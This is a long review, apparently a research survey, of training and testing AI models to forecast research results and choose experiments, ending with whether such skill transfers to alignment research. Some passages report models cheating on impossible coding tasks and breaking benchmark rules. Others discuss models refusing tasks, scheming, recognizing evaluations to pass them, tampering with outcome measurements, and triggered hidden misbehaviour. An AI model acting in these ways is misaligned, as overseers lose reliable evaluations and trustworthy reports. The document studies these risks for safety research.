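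The ranking of search results can also reveal what happened later. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. In research, a search engine might rank an obscure 2023 paper first because hundreds of later papers cite it, which would reveal that the idea worked. Removing pages that mention later events would not help, because the paper doesn't mention any. Paleka and colleagues suggest a search that only matches words, or one built with older models, though either may find less relevant material.

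Summaries can contain hints about the results even when the language model writing them is told to leave results out. Mule and colleagues checked the test summaries by hand for statements about performance and corrected or removed any they found. This check catches explicit statements of the result but not subtler signs. For example, an author might describe a successful component in more detail.

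Researchers can look for subtle hints by training a model that is too weak to forecast and checking whether it succeeds anyway. Paleka and colleagues did this with a small language model from 2021, using forecasting questions that other researchers had generated from news. It reached up to 80% accuracy on questions with four options, where guessing would score 25%. On yes-or-no questions that people had written for two forecasting sites, it scored only 55% and 59%, where guessing would score 50%. The generated questions must have contained patterns that revealed the answers. Anyone who builds a set of research questions could run the same test with little compute.

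The choice of questions can also leak answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of someone asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows the question is being graded in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and a "yes" could not yet be confirmed. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of one forecasting dataset and 10% of another allowed such shortcuts. Similarly, if a research question asks whether anyone will replicate a finding before 2030 and it already has an answer in 2026, that answer must be yes. A question is fair only if every possible answer could have been checked by now.

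Questions written from known results are also biased, because writers ask about what happened. One generated question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. No one would have asked that beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. A language model that writes questions from finished papers could make the same mistake by asking whether an effect will vanish above a certain model size only because the paper reports that it did.

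Training on one question can leak the answer to another. A model trained on the result of an election can infer who won the primary. Training on the questions in date order prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues point out that the model has then always been trained on the recent past, so it practices only short-range forecasts.

### How many outcomes are enough?

Even perfect labels must be numerous to show a modest skill. Suppose a model has true accuracy p on two-way comparisons and a guesser has 50%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of comparisons needed is

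n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)².

For p = 0.55 this gives about 780 comparisons, and for p = 0.60 about 190. If 11% of the labels are wrong, a true accuracy of 55% is measured as 53.9%, and the number of comparisons needed rises from 780 to about 1,290. Showing that training had raised accuracy from a known 75% to 77% would take even more, about 3,600.

The table gives rough estimates of how long it would take to reach these totals with new outcomes. Each training run counts as one comparison with an existing result. For replications, the estimates assume that a program as large as SCORE takes five years.

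| Outcome | Assumed supply | Time for 190 | Time for 780 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small training runs | 23 experiments in 48 hours on one GPU, as in Jaffe and Sherburn | 17 days | 68 days |
| Larger training runs | One every 8 hours on eight GPUs, the average in Wang and colleagues | 2 months | 9 months |
| Comparisons in new papers | 1,585 a year, as in Wen and colleagues | 6 weeks | 6 months |
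| Ideas that researchers carry out | 43 every three months, as in Si and colleagues | 13 months | 4.5 years |
| Replications | 274 in five years | 3.5 years | 14 years |
| Citations in the first year | Thousands of papers at once | 1 year | 1 year |

More machines would shorten the times in the first two rows, and more people would shorten those in the fourth and fifth. Carrying out 780 ideas at 103 hours each would take about 80,000 hours, or 40 years of full-time work for one person. Citations take a long time to accumulate, but many papers accumulate them at once, so waiting for 780 comparisons takes no longer than waiting for one.

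Backtesting avoids the wait for outcomes, but Paleka and colleagues show that the usable period is shrinking. Developers now release models sooner after their knowledge cutoff and replace them sooner, which leaves fewer months of events after a current model's cutoff.

These totals assume independent outcomes, but research outcomes are often correlated. If each method appears in ten pairs and the results within each group of ten have a correlation of 0.2, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, from 780 to about 2,200. Jaffe and Sherburn's prediction test has 1,173 experiments from only four tasks, and its reported intervals do not account for how much the results would change with other tasks. In their main benchmark, differences between tasks were the largest source of uncertainty.

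Even a large set of questions can fail to identify the better forecaster if the outcomes share a cause. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden fair coin decides whether all the visible coins land heads two thirds of the time or one third. The honest forecast for each visible coin is 50%, which earns an average logarithmic score of −0.69. Always forecasting a two-thirds chance of heads earns −0.64 if the hidden coin favored heads and −0.87 if it favored tails. After a thousand flips, a gambler who guessed the hidden coin correctly will almost certainly outscore the honest forecaster, because every flip depends on that same coin.

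In AI research, many outcomes might depend on a single unknown, such as whether larger models keep making hand-designed methods unnecessary. A developer who tests many models on one year of results may therefore select the one that most confidently predicted that year's trend. Testing on several separate periods makes this less likely.

Lee and colleagues suggest that when similar outcomes are scarce, a prediction market's price can be a better label than the outcome itself. When there are many similar events, their average outcome is better because it has no forecasting error. They describe a compromise from earlier work that accepts any forecast up to 15 percentage points from the market price in the direction of the outcome. If the market price is 60% and the event happens, any forecast from 60% to 75% counts as correct, so one lucky result can't teach the model to be certain. However,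 few research questions have a prediction market.

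## Using predictions to choose and generate research

A model that predicts results well can still be a poor guide to which experiments to run next. If a laboratory already knows how an experiment will come out, the result won't change what the laboratory does. An experiment is useful when its result is uncertain and would change someone's plans.

### What a test is worth

Suppose a laboratory is considering three changes to its training recipe. It can adopt each change untested, drop it, or run a test that shows whether it works. Let p be the probability that a change works, G the gain from adopting one that works, L the loss from adopting one that doesn't, and C the cost of the test.

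Without a test, the laboratory adopts the change if pG − (1 − p)L is positive and otherwise drops it. With a test, it adopts the change only if it works, and expects pG − C. The value of the test is the difference between the two:

pG − C − max(0, pG − (1 − p)L) = min(pG, (1 − p)L) − C.

The amounts below are invented and in thousands of dollars.

| Change | p | G | L | C | Expected without a test | Expected with a test | Value of the test |
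| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, a familiar fix | 95% | 100 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 85 | −5 |
| B, an even bet | 50% | 100 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| C, a long shot | 10% | 600 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Ranking the changes by their chance of success puts A first and C last, but ranking them by the value of a test reverses the order. The laboratory should adopt A without testing it and spend its money on testing C, even though C will fail nine times in ten.

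The Brier score also penalizes errors of the same size equally, even when their consequences differ. If C has a 2% chance and the model predicts 10%, the expected score is worse by 0.08² = 0.0064, but the true value of the test is 2 instead of 50. Predicting 42% for B instead of 50% worsens the expected score by the same 0.0064, but the laboratory would test B either way.

Rewarding a model for accuracy on experiments it proposes itself would be worse. An honest forecast has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.05 for A, 0.09 for C and 0.25 for B. Lower scores are better, so the model would do best by proposing experiments like A, the one change not worth testing.

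### Picking three of sixteen

Wang and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 5's predicted gains help to choose experiments. They divided changes with known results into random pools of 16 and picked the three with the highest predicted gains from each pool, since a research agent can usually afford only a few of its ideas per round. They scored the picks by regret:

regret = best gain in the pool − best gain among the three picks.

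If the best change in a pool gains 0.030 and the three picks gain 0.026, 0.012 and −0.004, the regret is 0.030 − 0.026 = 0.004. The two weaker picks don't affect the regret, so it is zero whenever the best change is among the three.

The table shows average regret in the five environments where Opus 5 could read past results from the same environment. Lower is better. The pretraining rows are in thousandths of a bit per byte, the next two are in percentage points, and the last is in tokens per second.

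| Environment | Random picks | Opus 5 alone | Better statistical method | Opus 5 with past results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining, 100M parameters | 13.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Pretraining, diffusion model | 10.9 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Training in mathematics | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Training in coding | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Inference speed | 4.3 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Past results from the same environment cut Opus 5's regret by 58.2% on average. In a second test, past results from only other pretraining environments cut regret by 52.2%. The first figure is the average of five percentage cuts, while the second is the cut in average regret. Averaging the percentage cuts in the second test as well gives 48%.

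A better ranking doesn't always lead to a better choice, because correlation takes every change in the list into account, while the choice depends only on the top. In the last row, for inference speed, Opus 5 with past results had a correlation of 0.88, against 0.62 for the nearest-neighbor method, yet its picks had more regret. Similarly, in Marin, one of the pretraining environments in the second test, results from elsewhere raised the correlation from 0.42 to 0.50, but regret rose slightly.

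The remaining regret in pretraining is also smaller than the noise. When the team reran the unchanged recipes with new random seeds, scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.006 bits per byte. Luck therefore partly determines which change ranks best in its pool, and a laboratory comparing two good changes once could not detect a difference of 0.001. Wang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these results. In the second test, each environment had only 71 changes, so the 200 random divisions into pools reused the same results.

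They also simulated a longer project in the 100-million-parameter environment. In each of eight rounds, 16 new changes became available and the model picked three, making 24 picks in total. It received the results of its picks before the next round, and changes it had passed over stayed available. Compared with starting from no past results, starting with 244 from the same environment raised the best gain found by 15.8%, and starting with 244 from other environments raised it by 11.6%. Both figures are averages over five simulated projects, again without intervals.

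The simulation treats the past results as free. Experiments in this environment averaged about $54 each, so the 244 local results cost about $13,000. Each simulated project had 128 changes to choose from, and running all of them would have cost about $6,900. A laboratory that had to pay for the past results would therefore spend less by running every change, unless it used the results for several projects.

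### Choosing experiments against human experts

In these simulations, the model picked from a list that someone else had written. Jaffe and Sherburn had models design the experiments themselves in the main part of TasteVal, which has eight AI research tasks. The tasks range from curating training data to making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model only describes each experiment, and a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, runs it. An attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 processor or 120 hours of elapsed time.

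Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two per task. The team paid them to read about the topic for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The best human attempt on each task is the expert baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier, the computing time the expert baseline takes to reach a given score divided by the time the model takes. Two attempts seldom end at the same score, so the comparison uses the weaker one's final score. The weaker attempt counts as using all 40 hours, and the stronger one as using only the hours it took to reach that score.

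- If a model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2.
- If a model finishes with a score that the expert had reached after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

The study combines attempts by their geometric mean, so these two would give √(2 × 0.25) ≈ 0.71.

A model gets no credit for beating the expert's best score, which would make the strongest models hard to tell apart. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Opus 5, then multiply the result by Opus 5's efficiency relative to the experts. If a new model is twice as efficient as Opus 5, and Opus 5 is 1.2 times as efficient as the experts, the new model's multiplier is 2.4.

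Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring everyone on only the other seven hardly changes its multiplier. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123, including salary, for a human expert.

A model can get a multiplier of 2.3 with final results only slightly better than an expert's, because scores usually rise quickly at first and then level off, so the last small gains take many hours. Suppose an expert has 95% of her final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model whose scores are always about 5% higher would match her final score in 20 hours and get a multiplier of 2. This may help explain why the multiplier of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only about every 15 months, with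 no sign of speeding up.

Real research seldom provides a score to aim for. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the metric and the validation data and told the model only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had the metric, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with experts who also lacked it. Both models built their own test sets in almost every attempt. Opus 5 often used public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

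The models also succeeded without inventing much. A language model with web access sorted 540 of their final submissions into four classes: known recipes with tuned settings, combinations of known parts, known parts with a structural change, and those with at least one part new to the literature. None fell into the last class, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so this result does not distinguish the models from the experts. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined known parts, 20% were tuned recipes and 8% made a structural change to known parts. Forty hours on one processor may be too little for invention.

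There is some evidence that making predictions helps a model choose research. In one variant, Opus 5 had to keep thinking while an experiment ran, until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions and its conditions for stopping a run. It was 1.38 times as efficient as before, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. The extra thinking also led to a much wider literature search, which could explain a gain without the predictions.

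### When agents rank their own proposals

TasteVal sets the problem, so it does not test the part of taste that decides what to study. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) left that decision to the agents. Six models each received seven recent papers on language processing, with their code, and proposed five small experiments per paper to show whether a direction deserved a larger study. Each model did this once as a single agent and once as a team of copies. The agent set a threshold for each experiment in advance and stated the probability that the result would pass it. It also ranked the five experiments for each paper by how much they were worth pursuing.

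Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last. Language models judged 194 to be sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the paper in a way few researchers would think of.

The experiment that agents ranked first was the one the judges later valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment the agent wrote first did about as well, trailing by only three percentage points, with an interval on the difference from −8 to 15. Agents mostly ranked their experiments in the order they had written them, and they tended to write the obvious ones first.

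They also seem to have favored safe experiments. The first choice passed its threshold in 47% of cases and the last choice in 29%. Asking another model to choose would not fix this. When models ranked experiments from the written descriptions alone, they put a non-obvious experiment that went beyond the paper first less often than random ranking would have.

Whether an experiment passes its threshold is a poor measure of how much researchers learn from it. Half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis, and a fifth of those that passed were inconclusive. For one paper, four agents tested the same idea, and the reviewers read all four results as support for it. Three of the agents had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. A model trained to propose experiments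 that pass could succeed just by setting easier thresholds.

The agents' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, better than the 0.240 from forecasting the base rate. But a fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five descriptions, forecast about as well. Designing an experiment therefore gave the agents no measurable advantage in predicting its result.

All of these judgments came from models, and two of the three main judges were also among the models tested. The agents also knew that every experiment would run, so a careless ranking had no consequences for them. Kanke suggests a next study in which agents divide a fixed budget among their proposals.

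Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports a test of Claude models on choices made during real work. The test used 129 moments in which an Anthropic researcher, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, took a detour before getting back on track. The models saw the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64% for the later Mythos Preview.

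Anthropic acknowledges that choosing moments where the person went wrong favors the model. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If that rate also holds for Mythos Preview, it would beat researchers overall only if more than two thirds of their decisions were detours. The judge also had information about where the researcher's step had led, but nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so it could only predict where they would have led. The comparison is better evidence that models are improving than that they choose better than people.

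### Rewarding ideas before anyone tries them

Researchers can also use one model's judgments to train another to write research ideas. Tong and colleagues trained Scientific Judge to predict which of two papers will get more citations, then used its judgments to train Scientific Thinker. Scientific Thinker reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. In one example, it read a paper on the limits of reinforcement learning for language models and proposed a method that rewards a model for exploring where it is uncertain.

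Such a task has no correct answer, so the reward comes from a tournament. The model writes several ideas for the same paper, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With four ideas, one that beats two of the other three earns 2/3. The starting points were 4,000 papers from January to July 2025.

Three other language models voted on whether the trained or the untrained model's idea had more potential impact. The larger of two trained models won 81.5% of these votes on papers from the training period and 83.0% on later papers. Its win rate against three leading commercial and open models rose from 30% to 54%.

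Most of this improvement came from learning to write what language models prefer. When the team repeated the training with an ordinary language model as the judge, the larger model still won 73.0% and 70.5% of the votes. Training the judge on citations added about 9 to 12 points.

Nobody has carried out any of the ideas, and Tong and colleagues list this as a limitation. It is a serious limitation because Si and colleagues found that model-written ideas become much less appealing once someone tries them. The title and abstract of an untested idea can claim any result. The judge was trained on real papers, whose abstracts mostly report results that were actually obtained, so it wasn't trained to recognize claims that would fail when tested.

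The alternative is to run the ideas and learn from the results. *Towards execution-grounded automated AI research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Kanke cites, does this with large batches of ideas. Persuasive writing cannot change an experiment's result, but running an experiment is far more expensive than getting a judge's opinion. Running four ideas for each of 4,000 papers, at the $127 that Wang and colleagues estimate for a typical experiment, would cost about $2 million. Learning from executed ideas also works only when an idea's merit shows up in a score soon afterwards.

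Rewarding each idea by its own result can also favor safe ideas when a laboratory would gain more from trying many risky ones. Suppose a safe idea always gains 1 point, while a risky one gains 5 points 10% of the time and otherwise nothing. Training favors the safe idea because the risky one averages only 0.5 points. But a laboratory that tries 20 different risky ideas and keeps the best can expect to gain 4.4 points, compared with 1 point if it does the same with 20 safe ideas.

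Using predicted results as rewards reduces the number of real runs needed. Wang and colleagues describe a system that does this, from *Scaling automatic research agents via world models* (2026) by Yang, Sarwar and colleagues. A language model predicts the outcome of each solution that an agent writes, and some real runs correct the bias in these predictions.

### How optimization degrades a predictor

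A predictor can be accurate on ordinary proposals and still fail when another system searches for proposals that the predictor rates highly. Even random errors matter, because the highest-rated proposal is likely to be one that the predictor overrated. Suppose the proposals' true values and the predictor's errors both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-rated of 16 proposals then has an average rating of about 2.5 and an average true value of about 1.25. For the highest-rated of 1,000, the figures are about 4.6 and 2.3. Searching more proposals still finds better ones, but it also widens the gap between rating and true value.

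A systematic error does more damage. Suppose one idea in 1,000 has a feature that the judge overrates so much that the idea beats every sound one. A pool of 16 contains such an idea only 1.6% of the time, so the flaw hardly matters for picking from a list. But a model that writes 16,000 ideas during training will produce about 16 ideas with the feature. Each earns the highest reward, so training makes the feature more common until most ideas have it. If a citation judge overrates fashionable topics, for example, the generator will learn to write about them. Testing the judge on published papers would not reveal the problem, because few of them have the feature to that degree.

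A model scored on real outcomes can still raise its score by exploiting how those outcomes are measured. In TasteVal, a language model checked every submission for scores obtained by breaking the rules, and the team confirmed the flagged cases by hand. The most common violation was training on the validation data. The check found no violations in the final submissions of the four current leading models, which Jaffe and Sherburn credit partly to careful task design.

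Measurements can also mislead even when no one breaks a rule. In Arun's example, a developer asks which technique for auditing AI systems will be most effective, and measures effectiveness by how well each technique finds flaws that researchers planted in test models. The forecaster is then rewarded for naming a technique that is good at finding planted flaws, even if that technique misses real ones. Arun considers recursive forecasting, his proposal for using later forecasts to reward earlier ones, fragile in the same way. If a developer trained another model to earn favorable forecasts, that model could learn to tamper with whatever eventually determines whether they were correct.

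Forecasts can also cause the results they predict. In another of Arun's examples, several AI companies ask a model whether their competitors will stay cautious. It predicts that they won't, so each company decides that waiting is too risky, and the forecast comes true.

Research funding could produce the same loop. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of success with full funding and 20% with half, and the laboratory halves the funding of any project whose forecast is below 50%. Forecasts of 60% and 20% are then both accurate, because each leads to the funding that makes it true. But the expected Brier score is 0.24 for the first and 0.16 for the second, and lower is better, so a model trained on this score would do better by forecasting 20%, which makes the project more likely to fail. The laboratory can avoid part of this problem by asking for the chance of success at each level of funding.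 It will only see the result for the level it chose, however, so a model could stay wrong about the other level indefinitely.

### What it costs to keep testing rejected ideas

Rejected ideas also lack results, and running a random sample of them would supply some. Existing figures allow a rough estimate of the cost.

Suppose a laboratory picks three of 16 ideas in each round, as in the tests above, and also runs a random 5% of the other 13. That is an average of 0.65 extra experiments per round, or about $83 at $127 each. Running the three picks costs $381 and scoring all 16 ideas costs about $6, so the random sample raises the total cost by roughly a fifth. Over 100 rounds, the laboratory would spend about $8,300 on 65 results it would otherwise not have.

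Sixty-five results are enough to reveal a large overall error in the model's predictions for rejected ideas. If the model gives these ideas a 10% chance of success and the true rate is 40%, about 26 of the 65 would succeed instead of the expected 6 or 7. But a kind of idea that makes up a tenth of the rejected ideas would supply only 6 or 7 results, so the model's errors on that kind could go unnoticed for another 100 rounds. The laboratory can sample more of the ideas on which several models disagree, provided it gives those results less weight in training.

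Other safeguards are cheaper. Rerunning each round's winner twice with new seeds costs about $254 and makes the choice depend much less on luck. A laboratory can also keep a second judge that never supplies rewards and stop training the generator when the two judges' ratings start to diverge, though this fails if both judges make the same mistake. For a generator that writes 16,000 ideas, running a random 1% of them would cost about $20,000 and directly test whether rising ratings still mean better results.

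Wang and colleagues leave open how to balance immediate improvement against learning for later decisions, and the right balance depends on how much time and money each result takes. Sampling rejected ideas is practical when a result takes hours of computing. If people had to carry out the ideas, the same 65 results would take months and cost about $173,000, based on the roughly $2,660 per project that Si and colleagues paid.

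## Transfer to alignment research that has no clear outcome

A laboratory can correct its predictions about rejected ideas only if someone can eventually tell which ideas worked, and in alignment research that is possible for some questions but not others.

Some alignment questions can be answered quickly, such as whether a training method lowers a measured failure rate. AI agents already work on questions like this. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents develop training methods to reduce ten failures that public benchmarks measure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

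Other questions resolve late, such as whether a line of work proves useful. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The agents far outscored two human researchers on the test problem, but when the team tried one of the agents' best methods in Anthropic's production training, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

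A third group of questions may not resolve before someone needs the answer. A developer who wants to know whether a system is safe to deploy can't find out by deploying it where it could do serious harm. Bowkis and colleagues also count steering a whole body of research among the tasks that people judge badly, so part of research taste belongs in this group too.

Models can train directly on questions that resolve soon, and on slower ones once their results arrive. Training on outcomes helps with questions that don't resolve in time only if the skill learned from the others transfers to them.

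### The case for transfer

*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (Clymer, 2025) addresses the worry that people who cannot do a piece of research will train a model to repeat their own mistakes. Clymer proposes grading how the model forms its beliefs instead of the beliefs themselves. Graders would give the model research questions and score whether it updates sensibly on evidence and notices the important uncertainties.

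The people training the models would choose questions on which they have no firm opinion, such as how student loan policies affect university enrollment, so that they are less likely to reward answers just for agreeing with them. For a question like whether to deploy a system, the developer would consult several models trained under slightly different conditions. These models would do the equivalent of many months of human research and debate before giving a joint answer.

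The developer would use outcomes to check whether this has worked. Clymer would exclude everything published after 2020 from the training data, then test whether the model forecasts better than people and how much of the alignment research from 2020 to 2025 it can rediscover. The graders would already understand this later research, but the model would never have seen it.

He also argues that models must at some point carry over ability from easy tasks to hard ones, because a model that can't do this is not yet catastrophically dangerous. But a model could become dangerous through skills with quick, clear feedback, such as breaking into computers, while its judgment of alignment research stayed poor.

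Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) divides forecasts by how far ahead they look. Forecasts about tomorrow's news provide so many outcomes to train on that a model can learn heuristics nobody could put into words. Forecasts one to twelve months ahead provide fewer, but enough to compare different ways of reasoning. According to the essay, forecasts beyond a year would provide no ground truth to train on, so people would have to give the feedback.

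It proposes using the one-to-twelve-month forecasts to learn how to make the longer ones. Researchers would find out which kinds of argument, and which ways of working with an AI, lead people to accurate forecasts, then apply the lessons to questions whose answers nobody can check. People should be able to understand these lessons. A reader can sensibly apply "arguments from analogy tend to work badly" to a ten-year question, but not a 100,000-word prompt that happens to give good results.

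Forethought would also have a second team make the AI as subtly misleading as possible. If people who rely on its advice then make terrible forecasts without noticing, they should assume that a deceptive model could mislead them about long-range questions too.

Training a model on old text in date order, as the commenter on Arun's post also suggested, would let researchers run these experiments over longer time horizons. Developers would have to choose this ordering before starting an expensive training run and might discover only halfway through that it makes the model worse, so the essay recommends small trials first.

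### The case against

Bowkis and colleagues consider a kind of training almost identical to outcome prediction. In their example, the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the training task is to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations. The tasks look alike, and a model that learned to predict those results might well come to understand what drives honest behavior, but the training can teach only how models behave in those evaluations.

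Suppose an evaluation has a flaw that lets a dishonest model recognize the test and behave well during it. A forecaster trained on the results will learn to predict correctly that this model passes, but will learn nothing about whether the model is honest outside the test.

Researchers could get around this by understanding generalization well enough to predict when a skill will carry over, or by finding a way to score the real task at least occasionally. Bowkis and colleagues regard both problems as unsolved.

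A second difficulty is that errors in a body of research tend to be correlated. AI agents that share weights and training data will make similar mistakes, human reviewers share biases, and papers share methods and assumptions. In one example, ten papers each give evidence that a new system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal), but all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave.

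As an illustration, suppose there is a 20% chance that the system is scheming. Each paper would always clear a system that is not scheming, and would wrongly clear a scheming one 30% of the time. If the ten papers err independently, the probability that all ten clear a scheming system is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If all ten clear the system, the chance that it is scheming falls to less than one in 600,000.

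Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case every paper clears the system whatever it is doing. All ten then clear a scheming system about 10% of the time, and the chance of scheming is

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 2.4%.

Ten more papers built on the same theory would hardly change this figure. Even if every paper were careful and stated its own uncertainty correctly, an assessment that treated them as independent would still be wrong by a factor of more than 10,000.

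People may also be unable to follow the arguments. A solution for a very capable system might depend on concepts that only AI systems use, or on patterns that an AI system has learned from vast amounts of data. Reviewers could also miss simpler mistakes if they are not the kind people make. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of an evaluation file, where the model under test can read it. Because training rewards work that reviewers approve of, the mistakes that remain will mostly be ones that reviewers miss.

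In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. That error delayed progress in physics, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to release a misaligned system, and the damage might be irreversible by the time anyone discovered the mistake. A forecaster would therefore have to answer such questions correctly without ever having received feedback on one.

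Readers of Clymer's essay raised a related objection. If a model can tell original research from work that its graders know how to evaluate, it can do the gradable work honestly and the original research carelessly. Hiding enough information from the model to prevent this might leave it unable to do the research. Some evidence suggests that models behave worse as tasks get harder. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete.

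A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that even ordinary experiments depend on conceptual work, such as deciding whether a measurement captures what the experimenter thinks it does. If so, a model trained mainly on empirical feedback will be good at that conceptual work only by luck.

These objections apply mainly to relying on a model's verdict when nobody can check it. Another reader of Clymer's essay distinguished this from speeding up research. That reader guessed that agents able to do week-long machine-learning tasks could make safety work five to ten times faster, even without any interesting ideas of their own. A model that predicted only the quick alignment experiments well would help speed up that work.

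### Matching the judgment of safety researchers

When outcomes are missing, we can still compare a model's judgments with those of experts. Baig and colleagues built the TASTE benchmark from their researchers' scores. It tests whether a model picks the proposal that a researcher preferred.

To get reliable labels, they kept a pair only if one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale and felt strongly confident about both scores after discussing them with a colleague. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. That left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

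They estimated human performance from researchers who had scored the same proposals but had not taken part in that discussion. For each proposal, they drew one of these researchers' scores at random. Excluding ties, the proposal with the higher score was the one labeled as better in 77% of cases. On the 50 pairs where one of these researchers had scored both proposals, agreement with the label was 83%.

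The spread of scores across the 19 models is about what guessing would produce. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60% and the worst about 41%, and the interval around each model's score is roughly ten points either way. Guessing on 92 pairs has a standard error of √(0.25/92), or 5.2 points, so if 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average and the worst about 40%.

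Fable 5 may still have some real ability. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both settings. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. If Baig and colleagues averaged the 60% and the 69% in the same way, it must have been right on only about 4 of the other 18 pairs, which is worse than guessing.

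This is probably because models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. When the team hid the prompt, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Much of the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers may therefore come from the model misunderstanding the task, which would be easier to fix than bad taste.

The human baseline is also weaker than "expert performance" suggests. The researchers spent about six minutes on each proposal individually and four more discussing it, and some proposals were outside their own area. The 77% figure comes from 85 pairs chosen because one researcher saw a clear difference, and its confidence interval is about nine points either way.

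### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose that one proposal in each pair really would lead to the better project, and that two researchers each identify it with probability a. If their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)².

An agreement of 77% then implies that a is about 87%, provided the researchers are right more often than wrong. But the formula assumes that their mistakes are independent. Researchers who read the same papers and attend the same workshops may also favor the same techniques. Two people with such a shared preference could agree 77% of the time while picking the better project no more often than chance.

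Scoring by agreement can also penalize a model for being right. If the labels are right about which project is better 70% of the time, a model that always picked the better project would score only 70% on TASTE, below the estimated human level. A model that had learned the researchers' shared prejudices could score higher.

Something like this happened when Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' earlier preferences. The models' explanations often cited techniques that a particular researcher tended to like. That is a sensible way to predict a person's choices, but it does not help predict how a project will turn out.

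TASTE can therefore show whether a model judges proposals as experienced people do, which is useful to a laboratory that wants quick feedback like theirs. Showing that the judgments are correct would require carrying out the projects, and even that might not be enough for proposals about future systems.

### Guessing the missing experiments

A small study from July 2026 compared models' proposals with the experiments alignment researchers ran, rather than with the researchers' preferences. It used four recent alignment papers, keeping each one's main finding and removing the follow-up experiments. Seven language models then proposed up to 64 experiments to fill the gap, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged which proposals matched an experiment the authors had run.

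With 64 proposals each, the models between them recovered all 8 hidden experiments from one paper, 10 of 12 from another, 7 of 9 from a third and 2 of 7 from the fourth. Results varied more between papers than between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered more experiments on average than the stronger Fable 5 on all four papers, but the samples were too small to support a firm conclusion.

The hardest paper showed that a model trained on a mixture of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes could seem well behaved until a question mentioned fish or the sea. The models proposed changing the proportions of the mixture and training the bad behavior away, as the authors had done. None connected the finding with inoculation prompting, the subject of five of the seven hidden experiments. In this technique, developers train a model on bad examples together with an instruction that asks for them,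 so that it will not behave badly without the instruction.

Even after the models had seen one result about inoculation prompting, they proposed the most similar remaining experiment in only about a quarter of runs and never proposed the two that went furthest beyond that result. This could be a failure of taste, since a well-read researcher might see the connection. It could also be a reasonable choice, because the prompt asked for experiments that would complete the paper, and this one led into a neighboring topic.

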